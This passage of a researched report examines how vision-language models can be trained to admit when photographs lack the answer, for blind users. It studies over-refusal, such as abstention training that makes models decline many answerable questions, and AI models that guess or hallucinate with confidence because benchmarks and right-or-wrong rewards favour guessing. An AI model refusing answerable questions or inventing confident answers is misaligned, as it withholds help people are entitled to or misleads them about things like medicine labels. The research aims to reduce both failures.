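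Some users would also rather decide for themselves what to believe. One man in MacLeod and colleagues' first study was shaken to learn how wrong the captions could be, but still wanted more information even if some of it was wrong. Another participant preferred to get less information if she could rely on it. Users can't make this choice if a model silently withholds every doubtful answer.

Refusals can also be needless. In Huh and colleagues' sample, the paid describers answered 99 of the 230 questions that the original VizWiz crowd workers had marked unanswerable. They spent nearly four minutes on each question, so they may have made out details that hurried workers missed, although some of their answers may have been guesses. Training a model to decline whenever the crowd did could teach it to refuse questions about readable photographs.

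Answering with a warning withholds less information than declining to answer, but people soon stop listening to warnings, and a warning on every reply doesn't help them decide which replies to doubt. One participant in MacLeod and colleagues' study responded "okay, whatever" to a caption that expressed uncertainty. Another found the confidence levels the least useful thing he heard because he already knew a computer had written the captions. Huh and colleagues' blind and low-vision raters found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blurry photographs repetitive, unless the blur explained why the model couldn't answer.

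Alharbi and colleagues heard mixed views on confidence ratings. One participant said that a rating of 80% for a scanned document would prompt them to find someone to read it. Another doubted that an app could calculate such a figure without the original document for comparison. A third saw no need for explanations, saying that the app either worked or didn't.

Listening also takes time. In the Maryland diaries, the user wrote 10 words and Be My AI wrote 160 in the median interaction. Hearing 160 words takes just over a minute at an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, although many screen-reader users listen faster. The app first gave a general description of the photograph, and users could ask their question only afterwards. Robinson (2026), writing for the university, describes a man who asked roughly four times whether his sausages were brown. He would have liked the app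 to tell him to stir them and wait another five minutes.

A refusal doesn't have to add to this burden. A woman looking for her television remote told the Maryland researchers that she wanted the app to say only that the remote wasn't in the picture. She could then have taken the next photograph without first listening to a description of everything else in the room.

Higher accuracy can help on any question, and users don't have to interpret a warning, take another picture or find somebody to ask.

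### What a useful message contains

A useful message tells the user what the model could read, which detail is missing, and what to do next, rather than only refusing to answer. For someone holding a medicine bottle, it might be: "The name is ibuprofen, but the strength is out of view. Turn the bottle a little to the left."

Telling users why the model failed shows them whether to take another photograph, and can also correct their habit of blaming themselves. If the picture is sharp but the model can't read the script, the message should make clear that the user isn't at fault.

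When the Maryland participants' pictures lacked the information they needed, or the app couldn't read it, sending more pictures solved the problem in 66% of cases. In those cases, declining to answer would do little more than delay the user while they tried again. But Be My AI's advice was too general to make retaking a picture easy, with tips such as holding the camera steady or making sure the room was well lit. Usually the object was out of focus or partly out of the frame. One participant photographed bottles from many angles and asked the AI how to improve the picture, but still didn't get a clear one.

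Participants in both interview-based studies of these apps wanted directions they could follow. One Maryland participant suggested cues like those on an iPhone, such as "tilt left". Alharbi and colleagues' participants said Seeing AI announced which edges of a document were visible but left them to work out which way to move. One preferred Aira's human agents, who gave instructions to go left, right or closer to the screen. Another suggested telling users to rotate bottles.

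A partial answer can also be useful. Asked about an illegible jar, a model or a human describer in Huh and colleagues' collection might answer that the colour suggests pasta sauce but the text is too unclear to identify the product, which may be enough for a cook. The same kind of guess about a medicine would be dangerous, because the user may remember the name but forget that it was uncertain. The warning should also identify the uncertain part. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants wanted the app to mark where in a document it was uncertain, which would let a reader trust the rest of a letter and have someone check only the account number.

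If more photographs won't help, the message should direct the user to a person. One Maryland participant took three pictures of a razor box, never got the instructions into the frame and gave up. After the second failure, the app could have offered her a sighted volunteer, since Be My AI is part of Be My Eyes, which began as a service connecting users with such volunteers. However, Aira has trouble finding qualified agents, and its human service costs more than its AI, according to Semafor. A volunteer or agent may also see things that the user would rather keep private, so the app should let the user decide whether to call.

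## Why might admitting ignorance be harder to train than reading Braille?

There are four plausible reasons. The right time to decline to answer depends on the model as well as the picture, ordinary grading gives no credit for declining, a model can decline too often as well as too rarely, and some kinds of training make models decline less. Each reason has evidence behind it, mostly from text-only language models. Much of that evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that developers have put far less work into teaching models to decline than into skills such as reading.

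### Labels that depend on the model

Developers can transcribe a Braille sign once and train any model on the result, because the correct transcription is the same for every model. The answer "I can't read this" is correct only from a model that can't read the sign, and it becomes wrong once the model learns to.

Such a label can quickly go out of date, as the two Llama models that Jangra and colleagues trained show. "I can't read this" would have been the right label for 258 of the 259 Braille photographs for the model trained on the 2025 images, but wrong for about three-quarters of them for the model trained on the better images.

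Developers therefore have to find out what a model can do before they can label its knowledge gaps. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) labels a question as known if the initial model answers it correctly and as unknown otherwise. The trained model should keep answering the known questions and decline the unknown ones.

A single answer is a crude test of whether a model knows a fact, because the model can be right by luck. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, collected 170 answers to each factual question from Google's PaLM 2-S. For each of ten prompts, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They counted a question as unknown only if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the questions. For 24%, the most probable answer was right under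 every prompt. The model got the remaining 40% right some of the time.

Labelling the dataset this way took more than 15 million answers, and developers would have to repeat the work for another model. The middle 40% are also harder to label. If a model reads a label correctly in six attempts out of ten, whether it should decline depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so developers can't label these examples from the test results alone.

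The best reply is that a program can do most of this work. A developer who has transcribed photographs of Braille can run the model on them and automatically compare its answers with the transcriptions. Reinforcement learning doesn't need stored labels for which photographs the model should decline to read, because the reward depends on the answer the model gives at that point in training. As the model learns to read, answering comes to get a higher reward than declining. Training a model to admit ignorance is therefore possible, but it is more expensive and specific to that model because it depends on what the model doesn't know.

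### One hidden dot

Evidence gaps don't have this labelling problem. Suppose a price sticker covers the position of dot 3 in a Braille cell. Dots 1 and 2 are visible, and positions 4 to 6 are clearly empty. The cell is an l if there is a dot under the sticker and a b if there isn't. In ordinary English text, about 4% of letters are l and 1.5% are b, so without any other clue

P(l) = 4 / (4 + 1.5) ≈ 0.73

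The surrounding text changes these odds. The hidden letter is almost certainly b if the next letters are "ottle", and l if they are "otion". If they are "ake", the word could be "bake" or "lake", but on a box of cake mix "bake" is far more likely, even though l is the more common letter. After a number sign, the cell must be a 2, because b also stands for 2 and l doesn't stand for any digit. In a batch code, there may be no such clue. The code could be B7 or L7, and the letter frequencies of English prose don't apply to codes.

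An expert Braille reader looking at the same photograph would face the same uncertainty. The reply "b or l, because something covers dot 3" is therefore right for every model, so people can label the photograph once for all of them. The user should remove the sticker and take another photograph.

Now suppose nothing covers the cell and dots 1, 2 and 3 are plainly visible, so the letter is clearly l. A model that never learned Braille may still give l a low probability, but only because it lacks the skill. It should reply "I can't read Braille", but once training has taught it to read Braille, the same reply becomes an over-abstention.

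Ordinary transcription training doesn't teach a model to report either kind of gap. When a dot is hidden, the training target is still a single letter, which is l in about 73% of cases if there is no other context. If the model gives l a probability of q and b the rest, its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −0.73 ln q − 0.27 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.73, so training pushes the model towards the correct odds. But a model that always writes its most probable token will write "l" every time. The transcription doesn't show the user that about a quarter of these letters are wrong.

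Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a general version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They show that the usual pretraining loss tends to produce calibrated probabilities, and point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. They also show why a calibrated model makes mistakes. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can change this by teaching the model to decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the same reason for saying such errors are not inevitable.

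### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models keep guessing after later training because tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. If a guess has probability p of being right, it earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero.

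A random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this rule guessing still scores better on average than not answering. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a benchmark, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

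Scoring Braille by exact transcription creates the same incentive. GPT-6.1 Sol's blank answers scored the same as another model's fluent inventions. VizWiz is a partial exception because "unanswerable" earns points if the crowd workers also gave that reply, which rewards a model for reporting that a photo lacks the answer. But if the workers could read a label and the model can't, the model earns nothing for admitting it.

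Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. In the earlier rule for when an answer is worth the risk, this means b = 1, c = t/(1 − t) and d = 0. The threshold is then

c / (1 + c) = [t/(1 − t)] / [1/(1 − t)] = t

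so answering is worthwhile only when p > t. With t = 0.5, an error costs 1 point. With t = 0.75 it costs 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and with t = 0.9 it costs 9. The last case matches the earlier example of the medicine label.

For the hidden dot, p is 0.73. If t is 0.5, writing "l" earns 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 points on average, so the model should write it. If t is 0.9, writing "l" earns 0.73 − 0.27 × 9 = −1.70 points on average, so the model should decline. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0, where writing "l" is always worthwhile.

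Stating the threshold matters because the best behaviour depends on it. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a cautious model may score higher under one penalty and a bolder model under another. Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks to adopt the penalties, because a few specialist tests of hallucination can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

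### Objections to the incentive argument

A penalty may not teach the behaviour it is meant to encourage. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), Wu and colleagues proposed a method that puts the threshold in the prompt, but reported that models did not behave distinctly at different thresholds. The 2026 paper presents another method, RLEC, which reportedly does teach models to adapt to the threshold. If so, better incentives can work, but only with a suitable training method.

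Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. Their scheme sorts replies into right, wrong and "I don't know", and treats every error as equally bad. It has no category for a partial answer, such as one that gives a medicine's name but not its strength. It would also penalise misreading a painkiller's brand as heavily as misreading its strength.

A benchmark score affects training only if developers choose methods that raise it, or use the same right-or-wrong rule as a training reward. The evidence about training rewards is more direct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often harms calibration and produces more wrong answers in other subjects. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that language models were already overconfident on mathematics, and that this kind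 of training made them more so.

These results support the incentive argument for language models, since they show that developers often reward models for answering rather than abstaining. They don't show that abstention is difficult to learn. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also describes a reward that takes the model's stated confidence into account, and reports gains in accuracy and calibration.

### Declining too often

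Admitting ignorance may be harder to train because the model has to learn to decline more unanswerable questions without declining more of the ones it could answer. Braille training has a simpler aim, since every extra letter the model reads correctly is an improvement.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) shows how badly training a model to admit ignorance can go. It compared three language models fine-tuned to abstain with their base models on the same 1,000 questions. Two of the three were fine-tuned with a method called Trust-Align. The figures in the table are percentages.

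| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 3 billion weights | 35.7 | 49.1 |
| After Trust-Align | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| Original, 7 billion weights | 57.0 | 57.9 |
| After Trust-Align | 89.7 | 24.5 |

Both trained models declined more than half of the answerable questions. The smaller one declined 395, including about 170 (43.2%) that the original model had answered correctly. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such training moves a model along a trade-off between answering and declining but doesn't improve the trade-off.

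The third model, Abstain-R1, did much better at keeping its right answers. Its accuracy on answerable questions was 44.9%, about four points below the original model's. *Abstain-R1* (2026), the paper that introduced it, reports that in the paper's own tests, accuracy on answerable questions rose above the original model's. During reinforcement learning, the model also improved at declining and at explaining what was missing. The two papers used different questions, so both results could be right. Either way, teaching abstention does not have to cause losses as heavy as those under Trust-Align.

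### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Skill training might also make models guess more. If every training example requires an answer the model could not have produced, the model may learn to give answers it has no basis for. Braille training looks like an example, because Llama could not read the images at first and every target was a full transcription.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with facts instead of Braille. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on a fixed number of questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", and varied the share whose answers the model didn't know. They then tested the model on other questions, which it could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining.

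The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and its test accuracy fell as it memorised them. The relationship was close to a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known examples the model had learned, divided by the total number of training examples, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the training examples are unknown, memorising them all lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. When training continued for 50 passes through such a dataset, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from its best value of 43.0% to 38.8%. Stopping early avoided most of this drop, because the model had not yet memorised many of the unknown facts.

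The researchers also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions, roughly 3,000 of about 6,000 examples, with "I don't know". The table, calculated from the published percentages, shows the results per 100 test questions when training stopped early.

| Targets for unknown questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real answers | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

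The model lost about 7 right answers and avoided about 35 wrong ones, which is worthwhile unless mistakes are nearly harmless. With longer training, accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%, so the relabelling seems to have prevented much of the damage as well. A fairly small number of examples can therefore teach a language model to decline many questions outside its knowledge, at least when the test questions resemble those used in training.

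In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the basic result with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 but doubted that the models had learned to guess. After the smallest Qwen model learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on facts it had known well fell from 93% to 78%. The researchers then taught models which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes.

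Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on the random codes lowered it by no more than four. If the training taught guessing, both kinds of name should have done equal harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts the model already stores. In the Qwen experiment, LoRA alone helped little, but they cut the drop in accuracy from 15 points to about two by penalising the model when its output probabilities moved too far from those of an earlier copy of itself.

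Both papers count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model could previously answer the question, so they mainly measure forgetting. That is different from failing to decline an unanswerable question. Braille also differs from a list of facts because a model that has learned the cells can read sentences it has never seen, whereas learning the location of one invented town, such as Bergadena, doesn't help it locate another.

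Another result from Kaplan and colleagues suggests that the harm from Braille training may be mild. When they trained only the attention layers, which control how information passes between tokens, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. Karamolegkou and colleagues also changed only attention matrices, and Llama still learned to read drawn Braille. In this respect, Braille looks more like a new task than a set of new facts. But the two experiments used different models and training data, and neither measured whether the training changed how often the model declined to answer.

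### Training models to reason

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that training a language model to reason can make it worse at abstaining. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question gives a dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give a dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. For some mathematics and science questions, the researchers deleted the background information needed to solve them. All the questions are text. A language model decided whether each reply was an abstention, and a manual check found that its judgements were 88% accurate.

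The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention was 24% worse on average after reasoning training, and it was worse even in mathematics, where the reasoning models were supposed to excel. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain when it was not.

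Kirichenko and colleagues also examined Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example replies and human preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question. A final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made abstention worse.

The exception to the early improvement was questions with incomplete background information, on which abstention fell sharply when the model learned from example replies. This matters for blind users because these questions are the closest match to a photograph that misses the label. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few questions of this kind. If they are right, developers could fill the gap by adding more.

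Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. Changing the amount of reasoning gave mixed results with OpenAI's o1. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without causing many more needless refusals. In Pramono and colleagues' tests on video, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more often with reasoning switched on. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that VLMs trained to reason about images stated their confidence more accurately than ordinary VLMs. The study compared different models, though, so something other than reasoning training could explain the result.

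### Whether learning Braille changes abstention

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how teaching a single skill, such as reading Braille, to a VLM that writes text changes its abstention or calibration.

The closest evidence comes from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written labels but doesn't write answers. Developers can adapt it to new categories by prompt tuning, which trains a small set of vectors that accompany the labels. According to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), existing tuning methods leave CLIP underconfident about categories it was trained on and overconfident about others. The paper's method improved calibration on 11 datasets without reducing accuracy.

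If VLMs that write text behave the same way, a model trained on English Braille could become too confident when it meets Braille in another language. Training could also make a model too cautious. SQuAD's mix of answerable and unanswerable questions may have taught Llama to decline almost everything. The mix of training examples may matter more than the skill itself.

### What "harder" could mean

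The number of training examples used for each skill doesn't show that abstention is easier to train than reading Braille. Llama's gains on drawn Braille levelled off at around 30,000 images. One method of teaching abstention used only 1,226 examples, but more might have improved abstention further.

Llama had to learn what the Braille cells meant, whereas most VLMs can already write "I can't tell", and probes suggest that their activations often reflect missing evidence. Abstention training may therefore only have to teach them when to give that reply. This advantage may not extend to gaps in a model's knowledge, because nobody has shown that a VLM has a comparable internal signal for them.

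Abstention could still be harder to transfer to new situations. Braille has 64 cells, and a model that recognises them can read words it has never seen, but a photograph can fail to show the answer for countless reasons, including glare, a finger over the lens, or a label on the other side of the box. Pramono and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that transfer is possible but uneven. The signal from videos with walls carried over to other scenes, but the signal from shortened videos barely affected the wall videos.

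Models that learned to read Braille from drawn dots also had trouble transferring that skill to photographs, but more realistic and varied training images largely solved the problem. Developers might be able to solve the transfer problem for abstention in a similar way, by training on pictures that lack the necessary evidence for many different reasons, each paired with a similar picture that contains the answer.

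Past neglect of abstention training may explain much of the remaining difference. Jangra and colleagues trained their best Braille reader on more than 276,000 images, with no examples of declining to answer. A fair comparison would train abstention on similarly large and varied data and reward the model for declining when it should.

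## Can a model be trained to decline when evidence is missing?

Yes, but training has so far worked much better on questions like those in the training set than on unfamiliar ones. In 2026, two research teams started with small VLMs that declined fewer than a quarter of unanswerable questions and trained them to decline 86% and 91%. But on other researchers' unanswerable questions, one of these models chose correctly between answering and declining only slightly more often than chance. Training usually makes a model decline some answerable questions too, and how many depends heavily on the method.

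The simplest way to train a model to decline is to use "I don't know" as the target reply for certain questions. Newer methods separately supervise the model's decision whether to answer, or its judgement of whether the picture shows enough to answer the question.

### Teaching "I don't know" by example

*R-Tuning* (2023) introduced an early method of this kind for text-only language models. In one version, the training target is "I don't know" for every question the model got wrong before fine-tuning. Models trained this way refused a very high share of unanswerable test questions, while ordinary fine-tuned models refused few. The main version keeps the correct answer in every target and adds an expression of certainty or doubt, so the model can learn from all the answers.

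*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts this training to models that receive documents with each question. The training prompts include helpful and unhelpful documents, and the target response is a refusal when the model lacks the answer. For a VLM, developers could similarly pair each question with one photograph that answers it and one that doesn't. But *Drawing the Line* (2024) found that only a few studies had considered refusal in models that take images.

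Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, trained VLMs to recognise gaps in their knowledge. They started from InfoSeek, a collection of factual questions about pictures, and used a stronger VLM to remove unclear photographs and questions that only required reading text. If a model failed one of the remaining questions, it probably didn't know the fact.

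LLaVA-1.5 answered each question ten times, with its answers sampled at random. A question counted as known if at least seven answers were right, and as unknown otherwise. This gave 20,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions, of which about 40% were unknown.

The cut-off determines how cautious the model learns to be. With a 70% cut-off, a model that answers a question correctly six times in ten is still trained to say "I don't know". Under the earlier rule for when an answer is worth the risk, this cut-off suits questions where a wrong answer does about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good, so it is too low for the medicine label.

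*Lost in Contrast* (2026) sets a much lower cut-off for counting a dish in a photograph as answerable. It labels a picture for abstention only if the model doesn't rank the right dish first and also fails ten separate attempts to name it. A dish named correctly once in ten attempts would therefore count as answerable, but as unknown under Song and colleagues' rule. For VizWiz, where the issue is whether the photograph contains the answer, *Lost in Contrast* uses the official labels.

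### Penalising needless refusals

After ordinary fine-tuning, Song and colleagues tried three methods of preference training, which use pairs of better and worse replies to the same question. For an unknown question, the better reply was "I don't know" and the worse one was the model's most confident wrong answer. For a known question, the better reply was the correct answer and the worse one was "I don't know".

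One of the methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here π(w) and π(l) are the model's probabilities for the better and the worse reply, and π₀ denotes their values before preference training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed scaling factor. When preference training starts, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1, doubling the probability of the better reply and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to about 0.63. CPO and ORPO are variants that don't need π₀.

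The table shows the results per 100 test questions for the 7-billion-weight LLaVA, with no examples in the prompt.

| Training | Right answers | Correct refusals | Wrong answers and needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 52.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 34.4 | 32.7 | 32.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 42.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 41.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 40.0 |

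Fine-tuning alone taught the model to decline about four-fifths of the unknown questions, but the model lost a quarter of its right answers. Preference training recovered nearly all of those answers but lost more than half of the correct refusals. ORPO is the most attractive option when keeping right answers is essential, because it added 12 correct refusals without a net loss of right answers. If errors are very harmful, fine-tuning alone may be better.

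Song and colleagues' main result is that the share of questions the model either answered correctly or correctly declined rose from 57.9% to 67.3%. That comparison used prompts with examples, and adding the examples had already raised the untrained model's share from 47.6% to 57.9%. With examples in the prompt, fine-tuning alone slightly lowered the 13-billion-weight model's share, from 69.4% to 67.3%.

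They also report that the training carries over to blurred VizWiz photographs, although it used only clear pictures. The model may have learned to detect when it can't answer, whatever the reason, or it may simply refuse more often. Either would make it decline more blurred photographs, so a fair test has to include readable VizWiz photographs too.

### Refusals that don't depend on the picture

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) show that a model can easily refuse more often without getting better at recognising missing evidence. They gave three VLMs unanswerable questions from the MoHoBench benchmark and varied the instructions. Telling the model to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the instruction came before or after the question.

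Another instruction told the model to refuse requests that "should not be answered", without mentioning images or evidence. It raised refusals by 18 to 41 points. In the smallest model, InternVL3-2B, it worked better than the instruction about evidence. Since every question in this comparison was unanswerable, anything that made the models refuse more looked like an improvement. Some of the questions were also subjective or philosophical, so a refusal didn't necessarily mean that the model had detected missing information in the image.

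Suresh and colleagues then compared ordinary fine-tuning with three preference methods, including DPO and ORPO. Training raised refusals more than the instructions did, but some trained models refused and attempted an answer in the same reply. For example, a model might say that it can't read the label, then say that the dose is two tablets.

### Making the decision a separate step

Rep2Act, the training method by He and Chen, makes the model decide before it writes its reply. The model first outputs one token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable. It then writes a reason, followed by the reply. For an image i and a question q, the probability of the whole output is

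p(b, r, a | i, q) = p(b | i, q) × p(r | b, i, q) × p(a | b, r, i, q)

where b is the decision, r the reason and a the reply. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its loss over every token, so in an output of 60 tokens, the decision contributes only a sixtieth of the average loss. He and Chen added three losses that focus on the decision and on whether the reply follows it.

The routing loss trains a small classifier on the model's activations just before it starts to write. The classifier averages the activations from several later layers, where earlier probes had separated answerable from unanswerable questions best. If it gives the correct label a probability P, then

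routing loss = −ln P

This is 0.11 when P is 0.9 and 2.3 when P is 0.1.

The margin loss acts on the model's own scores for the two decision tokens, v(A) and v(U):

margin loss = max(0, 1 − s × [v(A) − v(U)])

Here s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. Suppose an unanswerable question gets scores of 3.0 for A and 3.2 for U. U already leads, but only by 0.2, so the loss is still 0.8. The loss reaches zero when the correct token leads by at least 1, giving it a probability of at least 73% when only these two tokens are compared.

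A model can still choose U and then answer the question anyway. The contrastive loss discourages this by comparing how well the correct reason and reply fit after each decision. Let N be the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, so a lower N means that the text is more probable. He and Chen calculate

g = ½ × [N(reason after wrong decision) − N(reason after right decision)] + ½ × [N(reply after wrong decision) − N(reply after right decision)]

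contrastive loss = max(0, 0.1 − g)

If g is 0.1 or more, the correct text already fits the right decision clearly better, and the loss is zero.

Training minimises the ordinary language loss plus the routing loss, 0.2 times the margin loss and the contrastive loss. It first adjusts only the classifier, then the classifier and LoRA matrices together. After training, Rep2Act takes a weighted average of the classifier's probability for A and the probability for A from the token scores. It inserts A if the result is at least 50% and U otherwise.

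### How well Rep2Act works on its own kind of question

He and Chen tested Rep2Act with two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on the 300 VAD-R test questions, half of which are unanswerable. Action accuracy, the share of questions that the model correctly chose to answer or decline, rose from 56.67% to 86.33% for the 3-billion-weight model and from 59.33% to 88.67% for the 7-billion-weight model. A wrong answer to an answerable question counts as correct on this measure.

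The rise is large partly because the untrained models had no prompt to consider declining. The table compares the percentage of correct decisions for Rep2Act and for methods that don't retrain the model.

| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| Asking whether the question is answerable | 74.7 | 83.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 58.7 | 58.7 |
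| LVLM-LP | 80.7 | 87.3 |
| Rep2Act, final replies | 86.3 | 88.7 |

Semantic entropy samples ten replies and treats disagreement in meaning as a sign that the question is unanswerable. VL-Uncertainty also changes the picture and the wording of the question. LVLM-LP trains a simple classifier on the unchanged model's scores for possible first tokens. On the larger model, this classifier came within two points of Rep2Act, so most of the improvement there didn't require changing the model.

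Rep2Act produced better explanations than LVLM-LP, which inserts a stock refusal and lets the original model complete the sentence with a reason. With LVLM-LP, 26% of the smaller model's replies had the right content, down from 30% before any intervention. When a question asked for the number on a distant billboard, LVLM-LP's reply said there was no billboard. Rep2Act's reply explained that the billboard was too far away and out of focus, so a user would know to move closer.

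The smaller Rep2Act model declined 86.0% of the unanswerable questions, but also 13.3% of the answerable ones, none of which it had declined before. If questions were unanswerable as often as in VizWiz, the model would correctly decline about 25 of every 100 questions and wrongly decline nine, compared with 28 and 22 for the closed models asked to judge answerability.

He and Chen also removed parts of the method from the smaller model. Without the margin and contrastive losses, action accuracy was 73.0%. Adding either one raised it to about 78%, and adding both raised it to 86.3%. The margin loss alone increased the share of replies that contradicted the decision from 4% to 11%, but the contrastive loss reduced it to less than 1%.

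The form of the target replies matters a lot, even when the questions stay the same. When trained on short replies such as "I cannot answer", with no reasoning and no decision token, the model declined only 28% of the unanswerable questions. Adding written reasoning to the short replies raised this to 73%, but the model then declined 19% of the answerable questions.

### Rep2Act on unfamiliar questions

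He and Chen also tested the smaller model on TUBench, which it had not trained on. They report an average F1 of 53.3%, compared with 52.2% for GPT-4o and 37.1% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher, at 53.5%. F1 combines precision, P, the share of refusals that are correct, with abstention recall, R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 53.3% is lower than a model would get by declining every question. About half of the TUBench questions are unanswerable, so such a model would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 50%, giving it an average F1 of 65%. Accuracy is more informative here, because a model that declined everything would get only about 49%. Rep2Act raised average accuracy from 59.2% to 64.9%.

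| TUBench subset | Original model, % accuracy | Rep2Act, % accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about computer code | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| General questions about pictures | 71.4 | 68.2 |
| Geometry | 54.5 | 60.2 |
| Arithmetic with tables | 55.3 | 71.8 |

The biggest gain was on tables, where blank cells in the picture show which questions are unanswerable. Accuracy fell by about three points on general questions about pictures, the subset closest to what blind people ask. That subset has 500 questions, so the fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

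These tests used TUBench's own prompts, which mention that a question may have no answer. Without this hint, the model made the correct decision 56.8% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the original model. On UNK-VQA, another unfamiliar benchmark, the figure rose from 50.6% to 55.4%, but declining every question would score 53.8%. Little of the model's improvement on VAD-R therefore carried over to either benchmark.

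Rep2Act did not noticeably damage ordinary skills. Scores on three standard tests, including one of reading text in photographs, changed by less than one percentage point. But those tests contain few photographs with the flaws that blind people find hardest to avoid, such as half a label being out of frame.

He and Chen used photographs from blind people in training. They added 1,703 VizWiz examples that at least seven of the ten crowd workers had marked "unanswerable", and balanced them with 1,703 answerable questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions. A model trained on this mix could learn a shortcut, declining questions about blurry phone photographs and answering questions about tidy diagrams.

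He and Chen reduced this risk by excluding the decision token from the loss on these added examples, so the model learned its decisions from VAD-R. But it still learned to write refusals after VizWiz photographs and answers after school diagrams. He and Chen did not test the trained model on VizWiz, so it is unknown how many readable photographs it would decline. Adding answerable VizWiz questions to the training set would remove the most obvious version of the shortcut.

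### Rewarding the description and the judgement separately

A model can fail to decline because it misreads the picture, or because it reads the picture correctly but answers anyway. In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained a reward model, also called HumblePRM, to tell these errors apart. The VLM writes a description of the picture, a judgement of whether the description supports a confident response, and then the response. The reward model marks each step as right or wrong.

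Suppose a photograph shows capsules with no label, and the user asks how to take them. If the VLM mentions the missing label but then gives advice on the assumption that the capsules are vitamins, its description is right but its judgement is wrong. In one training example, the trace wrongly describes the lettering on some baseball uniforms as too blurred to read and concludes that nobody could identify the team. HumblePRM should still mark that judgement as right, because it follows from the description.

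The training set for the reward model contains 3,000 of these three-step traces. Half have a correct description and judgement, a quarter have a wrong description and a quarter have a wrong judgement. Half of all the traces concern ambiguous pictures, which can be interpreted as either harmless or dangerous. Reddy and colleagues couldn't find a large collection of such pictures, so they made them with three image generators. Other AI models wrote the users' requests and the traces.

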